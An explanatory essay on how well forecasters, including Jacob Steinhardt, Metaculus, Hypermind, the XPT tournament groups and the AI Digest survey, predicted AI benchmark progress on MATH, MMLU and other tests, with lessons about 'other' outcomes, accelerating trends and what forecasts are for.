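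He called better prompting a near miss, because the techniques were public and researchers had used them on other benchmarks. Later results support him. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its own models, gives GPT-4 87.3% with 32 sampled chains of reasoning, just under a point more than with the standard prompt. Gemini Ultra rose from 83.7% to 90.0%. For each question, Google used the most common answer among the 32 chains if enough of them agreed, and the model's direct answer otherwise.

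In December 2023, Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reported 90.1% for GPT-4 after researchers combined its answers to many separate prompts. They spent only a couple of days on the work. They tested the November version of GPT-4, so the gains in June might have been different. Nobody had published a score of 90.1% before the deadline, but it would have been just above Steinhardt's 75th percentile.

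### Four lessons and the "other" option

Steinhardt drew four lessons from the two forecasts. A new model can be worse than the old one in some respect, and developers improve their data as well as making models larger. He had overlooked both points on MATH. Companies may also raise scores with training tricks they don't report, and well-known improvements may go unused because nobody has tried them yet, as happened with prompting on MMLU. Two of these lessons are reasons to forecast a higher score and two a lower one, so together they are better reasons to widen the distribution than to move the median.

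He summed them up as a reminder to consider "other" options, meaning outcomes or causes missing from the forecaster's list. The idea comes from his course, where, as Steinhardt recounts in *The "Other" Option*, the staff had to predict which NBA player would average the most points per game in one week of October. He named five stars and gave everyone else a combined 23% chance. Neither the winner, Ja Morant, nor the runner-up was on his list.

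He later thought 60–70% would have been better. The NBA has 30 teams, so even if we count only the best player on each, his list left out 25 players. He had given LeBron James, the least likely of his five, 12%. If each of the 25 was half as likely as James, each should get a weight of 6. Together they would have 150, compared with 77 for the five stars, or 66% of the total. He then checked the first 18 weeks of an earlier season. In eight of those weeks, or 44%, none of the season's top six scorers led, and a forecaster would not have known in advance who the top six would be.

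The probability of "other" can be small. Steinhardt thought that only one or two films have a real chance of topping the box office in a given week, and that everything outside his top three might deserve as little as 1%. Misha Yagudin, a top-ranked forecaster who commented on the chapter, recommends that forecasters ask whether they could have forgotten an option that would sound plausible.

On MATH, the answer would have been yes. His two oversights there made a net difference of only one point. But he had probably expected better step-by-step reasoning to come from better prompts, not from the extra training he later credited with 8 points. If we count those points as "other" too, half of the 18-point gain came from sources not on his list.

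## How other forecasters did, from 2022 to 2026

In August 2023 Steinhardt graded his own forecasts and those of four other groups. He judged that the Metaculus community had done about as well as he had, or slightly better. He ranked the AI experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) next, then its superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records across many subjects, and put Hypermind's paid forecasters last. XPT was a 2022 contest that included questions on MATH and MMLU. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and trying to persuade one another.

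The order surprised him. A year earlier he had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than generalists did.

### Was the ranking fair?

The near tie at the top between Steinhardt and the Metaculus community means little, because he had moved his MATH forecast towards theirs and his MMLU forecast was already close to theirs. He ranked Metaculus just ahead because its forecasts were slightly higher than his, and he had been too low on MMLU by more than he had been too high on MATH.

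Hypermind's medians in July 2022 were 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. The MATH median was 5.5 points too low, but the result fell within the crowd's range. Steinhardt thought Hypermind had beaten him on MATH because its narrower distribution put more probability near the right answer. The MMLU median was 13.9 points too low, and the result was far outside the distribution.

That miss looks worse because Hypermind took forecasts until 14 August 2022, four weeks after Steinhardt had registered his own and published an essay explaining them. In that essay he called Hypermind's MMLU median too low. The wording of the question can't explain the difference from Metaculus, because Metaculus copied Hypermind's rules for its *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* so that both questions would resolve identically. One participant wondered whether Hypermind's figures included forecasts that people had made in 2021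 and never updated. Some may have been stale, but the crowd's median for 2023 had risen by nine points since 2021, so many people must have updated.

Metaculus users could revise their forecasts until the deadline, but their MATH forecast became less accurate in the last year. Their median was 74% a year before their last forecast, which was 76.3% according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. The result was 69.6%. Some of them may have expected the 78.2% from OpenAI's reward model to count.

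The XPT forecasts were harder to judge because the questions covered 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. Steinhardt used the Metaculus forecasts of August 2023 in place of actual results. Their medians for 2024 were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. He then used them to estimate the probability that the real score would beat each group's 95th percentile. This was about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for the AI experts. His own 95th percentile for MATH had a 7% chance of being too low.

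This makes one of the forecasters being compared the judge of the others. It also detects only forecasts that were too low, and it counts any unexpectedly fast progress in the intervening year against everyone who forecast before that progress occurred. The XPT groups did have a timing advantage, since they could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, and one forecaster cited Steinhardt's 2022 results as a warning not to underestimate progress.

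Steinhardt's other evidence against the superforecasters came from the tournament's first round, when their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva scored 50.3% at about the time they submitted those forecasts. He acknowledged that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva's result.

### The tournament's results

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, replaced the stand-in with real results by scoring the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

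| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did not do badly on the first three. Events with a probability of 21% or 25% should happen about that often, so it is not very surprising that two of them did. The superforecasters' misses are harder to attribute to chance, although those on MATH and MMLU, like Hypermind's in 2022, are not independent.

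Steinhardt was therefore right to rank the experts first, but he probably criticized both groups' upper tails too harshly. If the percentages are the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, all the benchmark results fell below both groups' 95th percentiles. That includes the MMLU result, which Metaculus had given an even chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

The experts' lead disappears outside AI. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and on climate technology the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts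 expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but they were right only about AI. Some of their success on MATH and MMLU may therefore come from optimism about technology in general rather than from knowing more about language models.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule. The institute cautions that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

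MATH and MMLU were neither, so the finding doesn't apply well to them. Linear extrapolation at the old rate would have put the MATH record above 100% well before June 2024, and Steinhardt's rate of 1.2 points a month would have put MMLU at 96% by then.

### Two benchmarks run out of room

In July 2022 Steinhardt also accepted the Metaculus medians for 2024 and 2025 as a stand-in for his own view, though he registered a separate median of 80.7% for MATH in 2024. The Metaculus medians can now be compared with what models achieved.

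| Benchmark and date | Metaculus median, July 2022 | Best score by that date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2024 | 83% | about 91% |
| MATH, June 2025 | 88% | at least 94.8% |
| MMLU, June 2024 | 88% | at least 90.1% |
| MMLU, June 2025 | 93% | at least 90.1% |

The 91% is the Metaculus community's median for that date, as of December 2024, when the question still had no official result. The 94.8% comes from Barnett's question, which closed six months before the later deadline. The 90.1% is Microsoft's 2023 result with GPT-4.

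The medians for MATH were too low, one by about 8 points and the other by at least 7. An 8-point error matters more when scores are close to 100%. Metaculus users expected the best model to fail on 17% of the problems in June 2024, but it failed on about 9%, roughly half as many.

The forecasters had also expected progress to slow down. Their median forecast rose by 9 points from 2023 to 2024 and by 5 from 2024 to 2025. The actual record on MATH rose by about 21 points from June 2023 to June 2024, slightly more than the year before. But this comparison depends on Steinhardt's decision to exclude the reward model's 78.2%. If he had counted it, the record would have risen by 28 points in the first year and 13 in the second, a slowdown of more than half.

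Models had already reached 90.1% on MMLU, so the median forecast of 93% for 2025 could be at most 3 points too high or 7 too low. With so little room for error, we can learn almost nothing from this question about who is good at forecasting.

Near the top of the scale, the testing method also starts to matter as much as the model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) says that developers report MMLU scores with non-standard prompts, making them hard to compare. Its example is Gemini Ultra, whose score had risen 6.3 points through voting among chains of reasoning, twice the gap between Microsoft's result and the forecast for 2025. Stanford CRFM therefore tested models with the same simple prompts and published every prompt and answer. But the Metaculus and Hypermind questions asked for the highest credibly reported score, so their results depended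 partly on how much work developers had put into their prompts.

### Do forecasters always expect too little?

Nearly every large error so far has been in the same direction, but the wider record only partly supports adding a few points to every AI forecast.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. For each question, Prieto found the result's percentile in the Metaculus forecast. If a crowd is unbiased and well calibrated, those percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a statistical test showed no clear departure from that. Within individual categories, however, the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of new research papers.

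These forecasts had no overall bias, but they were only a little better than spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. Prieto also doubts that all the questions were about AI progress. One was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

Surveys of experts show a similar split. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper described two surveys by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. The ML experts surveyed in 2016 turned out to be fairly well calibrated, but they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language. Experts surveyed in mid-2022 expected AI to take years to write a school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

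The best recent test is the AI Digest's 2025 survey. Its 421 respondents forecast what the best score on each of five benchmarks would be at the end of the year, and Epoch AI, a research group, compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (ML research problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
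| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |

Two medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The respondents expected fast progress, and half of them thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Respondents who gave such early dates made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate.

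The FrontierMath median looks more accurate than it should. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and that OpenAI announced its o3 model in the middle of it. That raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so the median combines forecasts from people who started from very different numbers. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7% in February 2025, when they all could have known about o3. Their median was 25 points too high. This looks like the reverse of the 2021 mistake, when forecasters expected little progress because they had seen almost none on their benchmark. The Metaculus forecasters had just seen a huge jump and expected more of the same.

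Respondents' reasons for their Cybench and SWE-Bench forecasts resemble some of Steinhardt's. On Cybench, many thought companies would be reluctant to publish a high score because it would suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. Steinhardt had also allowed for the chance that nobody would report a better result. On SWE-Bench, some argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve. Epoch AI thought the arguments for a high SWE-Bench score were broadly right and found it slightly puzzling that the score stopped at 81%.

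Forecasters also cannot rely on Prieto's pattern, in which benchmarks rise faster than expected and everything else more slowly, because the survey's largest miss was an underestimate of revenue. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Many had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year from a figure that was already some months old, but revenue grew about 4.8 times.

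### When the trend gets steeper

Cotra, who came third in that survey, also made forecasts for 2026. In January she chose five areas and named two tasks in each, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. She scored these forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

AI systems had clearly completed two of the five easier tasks. They had finished Pokémon games without special training, and several had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably also completed a third, making a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. They had not clearly completed any of the harder tasks, and they were far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. But AI had proved so many new theorems that Cotra considered her hardest mathematical task, producing a paper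 fit for a top journal, completed in spirit.

She concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the count suggests a smaller gap. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August, with 62% of the year gone, it had completed about three easier tasks and perhaps one harder one. Ten tasks are too few to show whether progress was really faster than she predicted or the difference was due to chance. She also left much of the scoring to two AI models, which gave different answers on whether AI could yet organise a child's birthday party.

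Her forecast of time horizons did worse, and by early March it already looked clearly too low. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Accelerating progress is a particular problem for forecasters who use a slowdown factor, because the average over a long window is already below the current rate and the factor lowers it further.

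For example, Epoch AI calculates that the survey's respondents would have forecast $19.2 billion for AI companies' revenue in 2025 if they had tripled the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion. Keeping only 60% of that $12.8 billion gain, the share Steinhardt used for MATH, would have lowered the forecast to $14.1 billion, less than half of the actual $30.4 billion.

Steinhardt had a good reason to apply a factor below 100% to the earlier rate of progress on MATH, where the first jump was partly a one-off. Forecasters need a similar reason, such as a coming shortage of computing power, before they predict that a trend will slow. Progress on MMLU had already continued at 131% of its earlier rate, and a forecaster who never considers factors above 100% will miss every acceleration.

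### What are the forecasts for?

Even an accurate forecast may be of little use. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere argues that forecasting is most valuable when it informs a specific decision. For example, someone considering founding a company can look up how often new companies succeed, estimate the likely returns, and compare them with those of keeping a job. AI forecasts seldom inform decisions this way. Sempere's examples include Metaculus questions about how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030 and what share of American GDP would come from software. He suggests asking instead whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or whether a funder will renew its grants, though he admits these might make worse forecasting questions.

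The XPT so far gives little support to the argument that benchmark questions show whose judgement to trust on larger matters. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the accurate forecasters did not favour any particular view of those risks.

Many decisions depend on when AI will be able to do something, even if nobody commissioned a forecast for them. A research group choosing a three-year project needs to know whether models will solve the problem before the project ends, and a company needs its safety tests ready before the models that require them. Someone who planned in 2021 around the MATH benchmark staying hard for years would have planned badly. Cotra and Piper warned in Planned Obsolescence that badly underestimating near-term progress could be very risky.

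Sempere thinks forecasting compares fairly well with alternatives such as think-tank reports, online debate and deferring to famous thinkers. He would not replace it with scenario planning, which may require even more assumptions about the future. In his experience, forecasters have often been more useful when they studied a subject in depth and wrote a report that included predictions than when they gave only the numbers. Steinhardt's 2022 essay is a short example of such a report, although he did not write it for any particular decision.
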